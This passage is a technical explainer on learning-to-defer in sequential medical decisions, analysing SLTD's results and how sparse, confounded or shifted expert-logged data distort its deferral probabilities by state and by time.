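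The sepsis simulation is more informative about states. Its 720 states combine heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. The treatments are antibiotics, ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure. Episodes last ten steps, and the measurements fluctuate more over time. For example, the probability of a random change in heart rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 by the middle of the episode. From time 3, the machine's policy deteriorates to random choices in every state.

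All three variants found the right period for deferral, and their curves over time looked similar, but their curves over states differed. The stationary variant's probabilities varied a great deal from state to state, which Joshi and colleagues took as a sign that it underestimates the long-term uncertainty in some states. Its reward was far lower than that of full SLTD and lower even than that of the machine alone, so calling the expert according to its probabilities left patients worse off than never calling. The expert's policy can also degrade over time in this simulation, so a call in the wrong cell may do harm. The curves over time alone gave little reason to expect such different results.

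Some variation between states would be correct, however, even though the machine deteriorates equally in all of them. Random treatment is more dangerous for a patient who depends on antibiotics than for one who is stable. States also occur at different times. If patients are mostly in one state before time 3 and in another after it, the true probability averaged over time will be lower in the first state, because most visits to that state happened while the machine was still acting well. Separating the correct variation from the error would require a plot of the true probabilities over states, which the researchers made only for the synthetic test.

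### The redesigned test

For the 2022 version, Joshi and colleagues changed the synthetic test so that ignoring time would hurt performance more. Episodes last 15 steps, and the effects of the two actions are swapped from time 5 to time 12. Action 1 protects the patient during that period and is harmful before and after it. The machine always favours whichever action is harmful at the time, so it acts badly in states 2 to 4 throughout the episode. A model that pools all time steps combines data from inside and outside the swapped period. These two parts of the episode are almost equally long, so if patients are in these states about equally often in both, the difference between the actions nearly disappears in the pooled data.

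| | Average total reward | Share of steps deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Full SLTD | 8.03 | 51% |
| Stationary variant | 5.59 | 100% |
| One-step variant | 5.58 | 100% |
| Expert alone | 5.49 | – |
| Machine alone | −1.80 | – |

This time full SLTD clearly did best. It also beat the expert by leaving about half the steps to the machine. The stationary variant deferred at every step, which is the same as using the expert's policy, so its probabilities were no help in choosing when to defer.

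The researchers also changed how they set the threshold. They tried 66 combinations of cost and threshold for each variant and reported the best. The best threshold was 0 for the stationary variant, at which one model out of 200 is enough to trigger a call, and 0.2 for full SLTD. The stationary variant performed worse even at its best setting, so the 2022 result is stronger evidence than the 2021 one that modelling change over time can improve decisions.

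The gap in the diabetes simulation shrank. With 13 glucose ranges and a machine policy learned on patients whose bodies do not change, full SLTD scored 36.9 while deferring at 40% of steps. The stationary variant scored 34.3 and again deferred at every step. The one-step variant scored 36.8, close to full SLTD, as in 2021.

The 2022 version replaces the separate averages over time and over states with a histogram for each time step, which shows how the learned probabilities are distributed over the states at that step. This is an improvement because a histogram can reveal differences that an average hides. In the first four-cell example, the averages at the early time step agree, but a histogram of the learned probabilities would have one bar at 0.5, and a histogram of the true probabilities would have bars at 0.2 and 0.8.

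A histogram still does not show which state received which probability. If a system gave 0.8 to the state whose true probability is 0.2, and 0.2 to the state whose true probability is 0.8, the histograms of learned and true probabilities would be identical. The 2022 figure also has no histograms of the true probabilities. Joshi and colleagues still describe the stationary variant as uncalibrated over time, and add that it underestimates the need to defer in states 2 to 4 before time 5. They no longer include the sentence about poorer calibration over states.

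The researchers replaced the sepsis simulation with records of 32,960 people treated for HIV, a virus that evolves in response to the drugs. Full SLTD scored 14.8 in one case study and 8.8 in the other, compared with 11.0 and 4.3 for the stationary variant. Nobody knows the true dynamics of these patients, so the researchers computed the scores in a model estimated from the data, and they had no true deferral probability to compare with the learned one.

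The work appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2023), *Learning-to-Defer for Sequential Medical Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Its abstract is unchanged from the 2022 version and focuses on the trade-off between long-term outcomes and the frequency of deferral.

### Later work on deferral over time

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for a related problem, in which an agent must decide when to act alone and when to ask an expert to take control. The agents have no contact with the expert during training and meet unfamiliar conditions afterwards, whereas SLTD starts from records of the expert's own decisions in the environment where the system will work.

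Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, consider a system that can issue its own forecast or pay for an expert's. They cite SLTD as earlier work on deferral under changing conditions, but point out that in their setting, consulting an expert changes which forecasts the system sees and does not change the quantity it is forecasting. A later consultation therefore cannot affect whether consulting now gives the better forecast, so the difficulty with later deferrals does not arise.

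In SLTD, it is mainly the patient who changes over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) observe in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that the method addresses the sequential nature of the task and is not designed for an expert whose reliability drifts. They study the case where the task stays the same and the expert's accuracy changes, as it might for a radiologist who tires during a shift.

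## What estimation error does to each kind of calibration

Joshi and colleagues named imperfect estimation as the first cause of the poorer match over states. SLTD computes its deferral probabilities from estimated dynamics, so the probabilities are only as accurate as those estimates.

In the synthetic test, eight states and two actions make 16 combinations, each with its own distribution over the next state. That makes 16 distributions to estimate if the dynamics are fixed, but 240 if they can differ at each of the 15 time steps of the 2022 version, so each gets on average a fifteenth as many records. *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the same factor for a related task. If the dynamics can change, finding a nearly optimal policy takes more data by a factor equal to the number of time steps.

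The records are also spread unevenly across states. Suppose there are 1,000 episodes and the expert chooses one of the two actions on a fifth of visits. At a given time step, a state that gets half of the visits has 100 records of that action, while a state that gets 2% has four.

The insulin simulator needs 31,200 distributions, one for each combination of its 13 glucose ranges, 25 actions and 96 time steps. Joshi and colleagues describe sampling ten day-long episodes, or 960 transitions. If those were all the training data, at least 96% of the distributions had no records, and the posterior for each of these was the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data.

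### The same gain with 100 records and with four

Suppose deferring is better by 0.5 points of expected reward, after the cost, in both a common state and a rare one. Suppose also that the posterior for this gain is a normal distribution centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of records. The learned deferral probability is the part of the posterior above zero:

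$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{0.5}{2/\sqrt{n}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}}{4}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

| Records | Learned probability |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.84 |
| 36 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

The correct deferral probability is 1 in every row, because SLTD compares expected values and deferring has the higher expected value however few records there are. The learned probability is therefore 0.01 too low in the common state and 0.31 too low in the rare one.

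If the rare state has 2% of the visits at a time step, its error changes the average for that step by only 0.02 × 0.31 = 0.006, which is too small to notice in a plot. With equal weights for the eight states, the same error would change the average by 0.04. The rare state's own average over time is 0.31 too low if it has four records at every step. So the learned probabilities can be accurate over time and inaccurate over states because the worst estimates are in states that patients seldom visit.

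### Which errors cancel

A real posterior would not be centred exactly on the true gain, because four records can be misleading. Suppose the centre varies across datasets with a standard deviation of 1, the same as that of the posterior for four records. The learned probability then averages 0.64 over datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.27. In 31% of datasets it is below 0.5, so carrying on wrongly appears better.

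This random variation partly cancels over time if each time step has its own records. The standard deviation falls from 0.27 for a single step to 0.07 for the average of 15 independent steps. But the average stays near 0.64 instead of 1, because the shortfall of 0.36 is present at every step.

Independent random errors alone cannot explain the 2021 pattern. A state's average can include 15 time steps, but a time step's average includes at most eight states. If all cells had equal weight and independent errors of the same size, the averages by state would be more accurate. Something else must therefore contribute to the reported pattern, such as low visit shares for the worst-estimated states or errors that keep the same sign within a state.

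Having too few records produces errors of the second kind. It moves the learned probability towards 0.5, so the probability is too low where deferring is better and too high where it is worse. Suppose deferring is better by 0.5 in state A and worse by 0.5 in state B at every time step, with four records in each cell and equally many visits to each state. If the posteriors are centred on the true gains, the learned probability is 0.69 in A and 0.31 in B. Its average is correct at 0.5 for every time step, but it is 0.31 too low in A and 0.31 too high in B.

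The ECE is also 0.31, because deferring is always better when the system outputs 0.69 and never better when it outputs 0.31. Unlike the system in the first four-cell example, this one is not calibrated by score.

These errors may not change any decisions. A deferral threshold of 0.4 separates A from B correctly. With a threshold of 0.2, which worked best for full SLTD in the 2022 synthetic test, the system would also call the expert in B. With 100 records, the probability in B would be 0.01 and the system would not call. A low threshold therefore causes extra calls in states with few records, which a cautious designer might want.

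### The pull of the prior

The prior can add another error that always has the same sign. Suppose, as in the earlier counting example, that the system starts with a count of 1 for each of the eight next states. If $k$ of $N$ records led to state 6, the estimated chance of landing there is $(k+1)/(N+8)$. Now suppose the true chance is 50% after the machine's usual action and 10% after the expert's. With four records of each action, the estimates average 25% and 12%, so the estimated difference between the actions averages 13 percentage points instead of 40.

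With $N$ records, this prior multiplies the difference by $N/(N+8)$, which is one third for four records and 0.93 for 100. The actions look more alike than they are, so deferring seems to matter less. If the same prior applies at every time step, a state that is always rare has this error throughout the episode. The errors can still cancel across states, because the prior understates the benefit of deferring in some states and the harm in others.

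Statisticians face the same problem when they estimate rates for small groups, such as infection rates by county. They often stabilise the estimates with a prior that moves each one towards the overall average. Lei and Si (2025), in *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion*, checked how often 95% intervals from such a model contain the true proportion. With a prior centred on 0.5, the intervals contained it at least 95% of the time only when it was between about 0.24 and 0.75. Averaged evenly over all possible proportions, they contained it 81% of the time with five observations and 88% with 50.

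### Pooling the time steps

The obvious remedy for sparse records is to pool the time steps, as the stationary variant does. Suppose deferring is worse by 0.5 at the first five time steps and better by 0.5 at the last ten. With equally many records at each step, the pooled gain is about 0.17 throughout. Applying the earlier formula for the standard deviation gives these learned probabilities:

| Records per step | Time steps | Right answer | Separate estimates | Pooled estimate |
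|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | First five | 0 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| 4 | Last ten | 1 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 100 | First five | 0 | 0.01 | above 0.99 |
| 100 | Last ten | 1 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The pooled probability is the same at every step, so it cannot be right both before and after the change. More data makes the estimate worse at the first five steps, because the system becomes more certain of an average that does not apply there. If the change happens in all states at once, the errors at a given time step have the same sign and cannot cancel across states, so pooling damages calibration by time.

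The correct value for this state, averaged over the whole episode, is 0.67. With four records per step, the pooled average is 0.74 and the separate estimates average 0.56, so pooling is slightly better calibrated by state, though much worse by time. With 100 records per step, the separate estimates average 0.66 and are better calibrated by both state and time.

Whether pooling records across steps helps depends on how much the dynamics change and how many records there are. For a transition with a probability of about 0.3 and four records at each of 15 steps, a pooled estimate is typically closer to the truth at a given step unless the probability there differs from the average by more than about 0.22. With 100 records per step, that threshold falls to about 0.04. It may therefore be best to pool for rare states and estimate each step separately for common ones.

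Joshi and colleagues made separate estimates in every state to avoid assuming how the dynamics change, but they note that knowing the kind of change could allow better use of the data. For example, if a patient's response to insulin drifts slowly, records from 10:00 help estimate the response at 10:15.

### Whether 0.69 is an error at all

A Bayesian could object that 0.69 is the correct answer for the rare state. Four records are too few to be sure that deferring is better, so a system that output 1 would be overconfident. On this view, the probability is a degree of belief given the evidence and should move towards 1 only as evidence accumulates.

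This kind of probability is calibrated by score when averaged over everything that could happen under the prior. Suppose the records of 100 states all lead to a learned probability of 0.69. If the prior correctly describes how the gain varies between states, deferring will be better in about 69 of them. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* proves a corresponding result for intervals, that one holding 95% of the posterior contains the true value 95% of the time, averaged over the prior. Lei and Si found lower figures because they gave every proportion equal weight instead of the weight it has in the prior.

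Hoff (2022) explains in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* that the guarantee does not hold for each group separately. In Hoff's example, the true group means vary as much as the measurement error does. The formula there implies that a 95% posterior interval contains the true mean 99% of the time for a group at the centre of the prior, 41% for a group three standard deviations away, and about 1% for a group five away. Hoff points out that people often worry most about the outlying groups, such as counties with high radon levels.

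The same is true of a rare glucose range in which the machine's doses are unusually dangerous. If deferring has the higher expected value there, every patient who enters that range gets a deferral probability that is too low. The errors would average out over other environments that the prior allows, but that doesn't help these patients. Although the Bayesian answer is a reasonable summary of the evidence, it doesn't make the system calibrated by state.

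The reply also depends on a realistic prior. A prior count of 1 for every next state makes a return to state 0 as likely as a step forward, although patients in the synthetic test progress towards state 7. With such a prior, the learned probabilities are not guaranteed to be calibrated even on average.

A method can be accurate in every group and still use information from the others. Hoff describes a way to use data from other groups to narrow the intervals while keeping coverage at exactly 95% in each group, if the measurements within groups are normally distributed. In a survey of radon in 82 Minnesota counties, these intervals were narrower than the standard ones in 77.

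### How errors travel backwards

The examples so far assume that each cell's estimate depends only on its own records. In SLTD, the estimated value of a state also depends on the estimated values of the states that can follow it, so a common state can have a poor estimate because it leads to a rare one.

Yue, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Variance Estimation for Q-Function Estimators in Finite-Horizon MDP Tree Search*, work out this effect for planning methods that estimate values by sampling possible futures. They split the variance of an estimated value into parts due to the immediate reward, the random transitions and the uncertainty in the next values. With more samples of the current state and action, the first two parts shrink to zero. If the estimates for the next states are independent, what remains is

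$$\sum_i p_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat V(s_i')\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of moving to next state $s_i'$ and $\hat V(s_i')$ is its estimated value. Suppose a common state leads to a rare one half the time, and the rare state's value has a standard deviation of 2. The common state's value then has a standard deviation of at least 1, even with unlimited records of the common state itself.

A simpler method treats the sampled futures as independent and leaves this part out. Yue and colleagues show that it understates the variance, because all the futures that pass through a state use the same estimate of its value. SLTD avoids this because each sampled model covers the whole episode. If the models differ on a later state, they can also differ on whether to defer earlier, which moves the earlier probability towards 0.5.

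Some of the inherited error cancels when SLTD compares deferring with carrying on, because both options use the same later values. The error that remains in the gain is

$$\sum_{s'} \big(P_{\text{expert}}(s' \mid s) - P_{\text{machine}}(s' \mid s)\big)\,\big(\hat V(s') - V(s')\big)$$

Suppose the machine's action leads to a rare state 40% of the time and the expert's action never does. If the estimated value of the rare state is 2 points too high, the estimated gain from deferring is 0.8 points too low, so a true gain of 0.5 appears as a loss of 0.3. If both actions led to the rare state equally often, the error would not affect the estimated gain.

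Inherited errors can damage calibration by time as well as by state. If the machine can reach the same rare state from several common ones, the gain from deferring is too small in all of them, so the errors do not cancel. The machine also visits the common states often, so the time average can change by much more than the 0.006 in the earlier example.

Pooling also introduces bias here because it uses the same estimate more than once. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of staying in a state at each step, so the chance of staying for two steps is 25%. If a system estimates the one-step chance from four records and squares it, the result averages 31%, even though the one-step estimate is right on average. Multiplying separate estimates for the two steps would avoid this bias. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a method by Mannor and colleagues for approximating the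 bias and variance that uncertainty about transition probabilities causes in estimated values.

Estimation errors can grow with the length of an episode. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews bounds on the error in a policy's estimated value. A classical bound limits this error to $H^2$ times the largest error in any transition distribution, where $H$ is the number of time steps and a distribution's error is the sum of the absolute errors in its probabilities. With 15 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and a largest transition error of 0.01, the estimated value could therefore be off by up to 2.25, out of a maximum of 15.

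This is a worst case, and Yin and colleagues give a tighter bound of roughly $H/\sqrt{n\,d_m}$, where $n$ is the number of episodes and $d_m$ is the probability of the rarest combination of state and action at any time step in the records. With 10,000 episodes of 15 steps, the bound is about 1.1 points if $d_m$ is 2% and about 3.4 points if it is 0.2%.

In their more exact formula, each combination contributes to the squared error in proportion to $d_\pi^2/d_\mu$, where $d_\pi$ is how often the policy under evaluation reaches it and $d_\mu$ is how often it occurs in the records. If both are 2%, the weight is only 0.02, so a system can predict the average reward of whole episodes well and still be wrong about what happens in a rare state.

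### Two hundred models or one

SLTD also has a source of error that does not depend on the number of patients. It computes the deferral probability as the share of 200 sampled models under which deferring is better, and another 200 would give a slightly different share. If deferring is better under half of all possible models, the standard deviation of the share is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/200} \approx 0.035$. With 20,000 models it would be 0.0035. But sampling more models would not correct the 0.69 in the rare state, because they would all come from the same posterior, which is based on four records.

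In the 2022 version, Joshi and colleagues tested SLTD with only one sampled model. The share of models that favour deferring is then either 0 or 1 in each run, as if the estimated dynamics were certain.

| | Reward, 200 models | Reward, one model | Steps deferred, 200 models | Steps deferred, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 8.03 | 8.01 | 51% | 51% |
| Diabetes | 36.9 | 36.7 | 40% | 30% |
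| HIV, first study | 14.8 | 9.3 | 34% | 52% |
| HIV, second study | 8.8 | 6.5 | 46% | 37% |

The researchers concluded that the data were enough to estimate the dynamics in the synthetic and diabetes simulations, but that uncertainty about the model mattered for HIV. In the first HIV study, the one-model version called the expert more often and still did much worse, so it chose poorly when to call.

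The HIV result is weaker evidence than the size of the difference suggests. The researchers computed the rewards in a model fitted to the data by maximum likelihood, and they warn that bias in this model may bias the analysis. If they fitted it to the same records that SLTD learned from, the test may also favour the version with 200 models, because the average of many sampled models tends to be close to the fitted model, while a single one can be far from it.

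The small difference in the synthetic test does not show that the probabilities were accurate in every state, because the reward depends mostly on common states and a threshold can hide errors in the probability. The versions also differed in more than the number of models. The researchers tuned each one separately, and the best cost was 0.01 with 200 models and 5 with one.

They also found, as in 2021, that uncertainty about the model made up very little of the variance in a sample episode, this time 0.233 out of 26.19. The 0.233 covers only uncertainty about the dynamics at the moment of deferral. The calculation treats uncertainty about the dynamics at later steps as irreducible, although more records would reduce it.

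Even a small share of the total variance can matter for the deferral probability. A variance of 0.233 is a standard deviation of 0.48, almost as large as the gain of 0.5 in the earlier example. If the gain from deferring were that uncertain, the learned probability would be 0.85 instead of 1.

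## What expert-logged data does to each kind of calibration

Joshi and colleagues also attributed the poorer match over states to possible bias in the *expert-logged data*, the records of what happened while the expert was choosing the actions.

### Actions the expert rarely takes

Deferring matters only where the machine and the expert would act differently, and there the expert has seldom taken the machine's action.

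Suppose there are two actions, and the expert chooses between them at random 10% of the time and otherwise takes its preferred action. Joshi and colleagues built the experts in their sepsis and diabetes simulations this way. Half of the random choices are the preferred action anyway, so the expert takes the other one on 5% of visits. If the machine prefers that other action, 40 visits to a cell yield about 38 records of the expert's preferred action and 2 of the machine's.

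Having only two records of the machine's action limits the comparison. The variance of the estimated difference between the actions is proportional to 1/38 + 1/2, or about 0.53. Four records of each action would give 0.50, so the 40 visits estimate the difference about as precisely as eight visits split evenly. In about 13% of such cells, the expert never takes the machine's action, and SLTD's estimate for that action comes only from its prior.

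The prior also distorts the two estimates unequally. In the earlier example, the chance of landing in the harmful state is 50% after the machine's action and 10% after the expert's, and the system starts with a count of 1 for each of eight next states. The estimated chance averages 20% for the machine's action, which has two records, and 10% for the expert's, which has 38. The estimated benefit of deferring is therefore 10 percentage points instead of 40.

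If the machine's action is the safe one, the estimates average 12% for the machine and 43% for the expert, so deferring looks 31 points worse when it is actually 40 points worse. An action with few records looks about average, which hides much more of the danger in a bad action than of the safety in a good one. If both situations are equally common at a time step, the average benefit of deferring should be zero, but the estimate is about 11 points too low. Missing actions therefore damage calibration by state most where the machine's action is dangerous, and they can also make the estimated benefit of deferring too low in the averages over time.

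More expert-logged data reduces this error, but slowly. Collecting 100 records of the machine's action would take about 2,000 visits to the cell. If the expert never takes that action, more expert-logged data won't reduce the error.

### States the expert avoids

A good expert keeps patients out of trouble, so the records contain few examples of the states the machine would lead them into. Suppose patients reach a state only after three of the machine's choices in a row, and the expert makes each of those choices 5% of the time. The state then occurs in one episode in 8,000, and a dataset of 1,000 episodes has an 88% chance of containing no example of it.

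For the sepsis simulation, Joshi and colleagues estimated the policy behind the expert from 200 episodes of ten steps each. This gave them 2,000 records for 7,200 cells (720 × 10), so at least 72% of the cells had no records, although some of those may be unreachable for any patient.

Errors in the probabilities for a state the expert avoids hardly affect the averages over time, as with other rare states. But an error in that state's value carries back to every state from which the machine might lead a patient there. More data helps only if the expert's patients sometimes enter the state.

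### Choices based on facts missing from the record

An unrecorded fact *confounds* the comparison between two actions if it affects both the expert's choice and the outcome. Suppose half of the patients in one glucose range have skipped lunch, which the record does not mention. The chance of harm depends on lunch and on the dose:

| | Ate lunch | Skipped lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 5% | 45% |
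| Reduced dose | 15% | 5% |

The clinician asks about lunch and gives the safer dose 95% of the time, which harms 6.25% of patients. The machine gives everyone the full dose, which harms 25%.

In the records, 95% of the patients who got the full dose had eaten, so the full dose appears to harm only 7% of patients. The reduced dose appears to harm 5.5%. The clinician gives the two doses equally often, so the estimated harm rate for the clinician is 6.25%, which is correct. The estimate for the machine is 7%, so deferring appears to reduce harm by 0.75 percentage points, when it would actually reduce it by 18.75. If calling the clinician is as bad as one point of harm, SLTD's deferral probability approaches 0 as more records of the same kind accumulate, although it should be 1.

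Confounding can also make the machine look more dangerous than it is. If clinicians reserve a strong drug for the sickest patients, and the record omits how sick they were, the drug appears to do more harm than it does. A machine that prescribes it widely then gets a deferral probability that is too high. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel across states. But an unrecorded event tied to the time of day, such as a skipped lunch, may cause the same error in every glucose range in the early afternoon, so that calibration by time fails too.

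Confounding could not have caused the result of the 2021 synthetic test, because the expert chose actions based on the same eight states that the system could observe. Missing actions and missing states are the only biases in logged data that could have contributed.

### Answers seen only after deferring

A system that keeps learning while in use observes only what its own decisions let it observe. A language model that answers questions, for example, may find out whether it was right only when an expert reviews the answer. Suppose deferring is better in 60% of cases in each of two equally common states, and the system starts with estimates of 0.4 and 0.8, which correctly average 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the system defers only in the second state, where the experts' reviews bring the estimate down to 0.6. The first estimate stays at 0.4 because no reviews arrive. The average is now 0.5,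 so the system has lost calibration by time even though its estimate for the second state is now correct.

Only underestimates persist in this case, but in a clinic overestimates may persist instead. The patient's outcome is visible whoever acts, and old records already cover the expert's actions. When the system acts without deferring, it collects the missing records of the machine's action. These are free of confounding because the machine acts only on recorded information. When the system defers, it collects more records of the expert's actions. If it retrains on the new data, a deferral probability that is too low tends to correct itself, while one that is too high can last indefinitely. More data fixes these lasting errors only if the system sometimes acts against its current estimate.

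### One expert or several

Joshi and colleagues assume that a single policy generated all the data, an assumption they call untestable in general. Suppose that, in the records, patients in one state got the preferred action 70% of the time. One clinician may have varied the treatment, or two clinicians may have disagreed, with the first choosing that action 95% of the time and the second 45%. If the machine never chooses it, and it earns one point more reward than the alternative, deferring gains 0.95 points with the first clinician and 0.45 with the second. If each call subtracts 0.6 points, the pooled gain of 0.70 justifies calling every time, although only the first clinician is worth calling.

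If the same clinician treats a patient for a whole episode, successive choices for that patient will resemble each other, which might reveal that the data came from two clinicians. But a hidden fact about the patient could cause the same resemblance.

The assumption is hard to believe for the HIV records in the 2022 version. They come from a database of treatments given between 1983 and 2018, and clinicians probably didn't follow a single rule for all 35 years. The system may also change how the expert acts. Joshi et al. suggest telling the clinician how uncertain the model is, so that in unusual cases the clinician can depart from normal practice and consult colleagues. This might help the patient, but the clinician would no longer be following the policy in the records.

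### Why the averages separate after deployment

In the four-cell example, averages that matched under one mix of states differed under another. Once the machine starts to act, the system's own errors can change the mix.

Suppose a patient can be in one of two states, A or B. When the expert is in control, the patient moves to the other state with probability 0.2 per step, so patients spend half their time in each. When the machine is in control in B, the patient leaves B with probability only 0.05 per step.

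| | True probability | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 |

On the expert's records, the true and learned averages are both 0.4. With a threshold of 0.4, the system defers in A, where it doesn't need to, and keeps control in B, where it should defer. Patients now enter B as often as before but leave it a quarter as often, so the share of time spent in B rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 80%. The true average rises to 0.52 and the learned one falls to 0.34, because the underestimate in B keeps patients there longer and so gets more weight in the average.

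Calibration by state can fail in a similar way. If the expert's patients reached a state only at night but the machine leads patients into it in the morning, the state's average gives more weight to morning cells, which may have different errors. Reweighting the logged cases to match the new mix works only for cells that occur in the logs.

### Bounds instead of estimates

Since confounding does not shrink with more data, several methods estimate a range for each action's outcome and defer when the ranges don't show which action is better. In *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding*, Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues (2021) deferred whenever the interval for the difference between two treatments included zero. They tested the rule on IHDP, a dataset that combines real descriptions of infants with simulated outcomes, after hiding one variable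 from the model. As they deferred more cases, the error rate on the rest fell, both with intervals that accounted only for the hidden variable and with intervals that accounted only for the lack of similar or comparable cases. They concluded that all these sources of ignorance matter, so a bound for confounding alone would not account for rare actions and rare states. In *B-Learner*, Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with a new way of computing the intervals.

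Such intervals need an assumption about how strongly the hidden fact can influence the expert. The usual one is the *marginal sensitivity model*. Let $e(x)$ be the share of cases with description $x$ in which the expert chose a given action, and $e(x,u)$ the share among those that also have the hidden fact $u$. The model assumes that

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))} \;\le\; \Lambda$$

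When $\Lambda = 1$, there is no confounding. In the lunch example, the odds of getting the full dose are 1 overall, 19 for patients who ate, and 1/19 for those who did not, so $\Lambda$ must be at least 19.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, turn the intervals into a deferral probability. If $I_0$ and $I_1$ are the ranges for the average outcome of the two actions, the probability is the length of their overlap divided by the length they cover together:

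$$p_{\text{defer}} = \frac{|I_0 \cap I_1|}{|I_0 \cup I_1|}$$

For the lunch example, the recorded harm rates of 7% and 5.5% give these results:

| Assumed $\Lambda$ | Harm if all get the full dose | Harm if all get the reduced dose | Deferral probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 5.3–10.5% | 4.1–8.3% | 0.47 |
| 19 | 3.7–51% | 2.9–50% | 0.97 |

The true rate for the full dose, 25%, lies outside the range for $\Lambda = 2$. The records are the same in every row, so they cannot show which $\Lambda$ is right, and the deferral probability depends heavily on an assumed $\Lambda$.

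The overlap also doesn't measure how often deferring would turn out better. In an example from Li and colleagues, the ranges are 5–15 and 8–18, and the deferral probability is 7/13 ≈ 0.54. The ranges would be just as wide if the hidden fact had no effect on the outcome, but the expert would then have no advantage. A system trained on this target will tend to defer too often in states where clinicians know nothing useful beyond the record. This may be a sensible precaution, but it is a deliberate departure from calibration by state.

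Li and colleagues tested their method in a simulation where the true $\Lambda$ was about 12. Its performance stayed stable as they varied the assumed value from about 1.1 to 55, while two other deferral methods did much worse when the assumed value was far from the true one. On 200 versions of IHDP, the method achieved a higher average outcome than nearly all the other learned policies. It also deferred less than a third as often as CARED, an earlier method whose training target is noisier because it uses each patient's own outcome. These tests measured outcomes and deferral rates, so they do not show whether the deferral probabilities were calibrated.

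The method handles one decision between two actions and assumes that the expert who takes over is the one who produced the data. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) also trains a deferral rule to withstand hidden confounding, and reports better results than either the algorithm or the human achieves alone. Its approach relies on human decision-makers using the unrecorded facts well. If they use them badly, deferring to them when the bounds are wide leads to worse outcomes.

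### Filling in missing expert answers

In one-step deferral, the missing data are usually the expert's answers. Standard training needs every expert's answer to every training case, which is expensive to collect. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) starts from a few answers by each expert. Its model summarises these answers as a description of the expert, uses the description to predict how the expert would have answered the other cases, and trains the deferral system on the predictions. It can also adapt to a new expert after training. On three datasets, performance quickly approached that of an ideal reference system.

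This assumes that an expert's few answers are representative. If a radiologist's sample contains no scans of children, the predicted answers for children come from other scans and other radiologists. An error in those predictions would affect the whole group, so it would be an error by state, and generating more of them would not reduce it.

### Learning while deferring

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) studies a system that learns its own reliability from expert reviews. A language model answers each question 20 times, and the share of answers that match the most common one is the confidence score. The system can either output the most common answer or defer the question to an expert, who is always right. It learns whether the model was right only if it defers, and only after the question has waited in a queue.

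A greedy system uses the accuracy observed so far at each score. If its first few reviews at some score are favourable by chance, it stops deferring there and gets no further reviews to correct the estimate. The researchers' algorithm, KL-PBD, instead uses the lowest accuracy still plausible given the completed reviews, and accounts for the effect of each deferral on the queue. It therefore defers most where it has little evidence.

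The researchers measured *regret*, the extra cost compared with a system that knows the true accuracies. A wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and each question in the queue costs 0.03 per round. For the model Qwen3-4B, the average regret after 100,000 questions was:

| | School maths | Competition maths | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Confidence score taken as accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
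| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant | 35 | 108 | 40 |

The greedy system did not improve with more questions. On the medical exams, its regret grew from 234 after 10,000 questions to 4,718 after 200,000, while KL-PBD's grew from 52 to 115. The greedy system's regret also depended heavily on chance. With a smaller model on competition maths, it ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs, and the runs that deferred least tended to have the highest regret.

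KL-PBD makes good decisions by overstating the need to defer at scores with few reviews, so its estimates are not calibrated there. Halfway through one run on medical questions, with two questions in the queue, it still deferred at scores up to 30%, although the best policy would have accepted answers scoring above 5%. The overstatement takes longer to correct when the model is accurate, because fewer answers are deferred and reviewed. On school maths, Saketos and colleagues counted 2,649 reviews for Qwen3-4B by the halfway point and 9,901 for a weaker model.

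The method assumes that questions arrive independently of earlier decisions. In the insulin example, a patient's next state depends on the last dose, so the method's guarantees do not apply.

A system can also keep gathering evidence by occasionally acting at random. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that gets feedback only on the action it takes, which is either its own prediction or a call to one of the experts then available. The paper's bound on regret grows as $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, so a thousand times as many rounds reduces the bound per round tenfold. The bound assumes, among other things, that the system scores its options with linear functions of the input. In a clinic, random choices would also provide the missing records of the machine's actions, but some patients would get treatment chosen by chance.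 KL-PBD explores only by asking the expert, which takes the expert's time but puts no one at risk.

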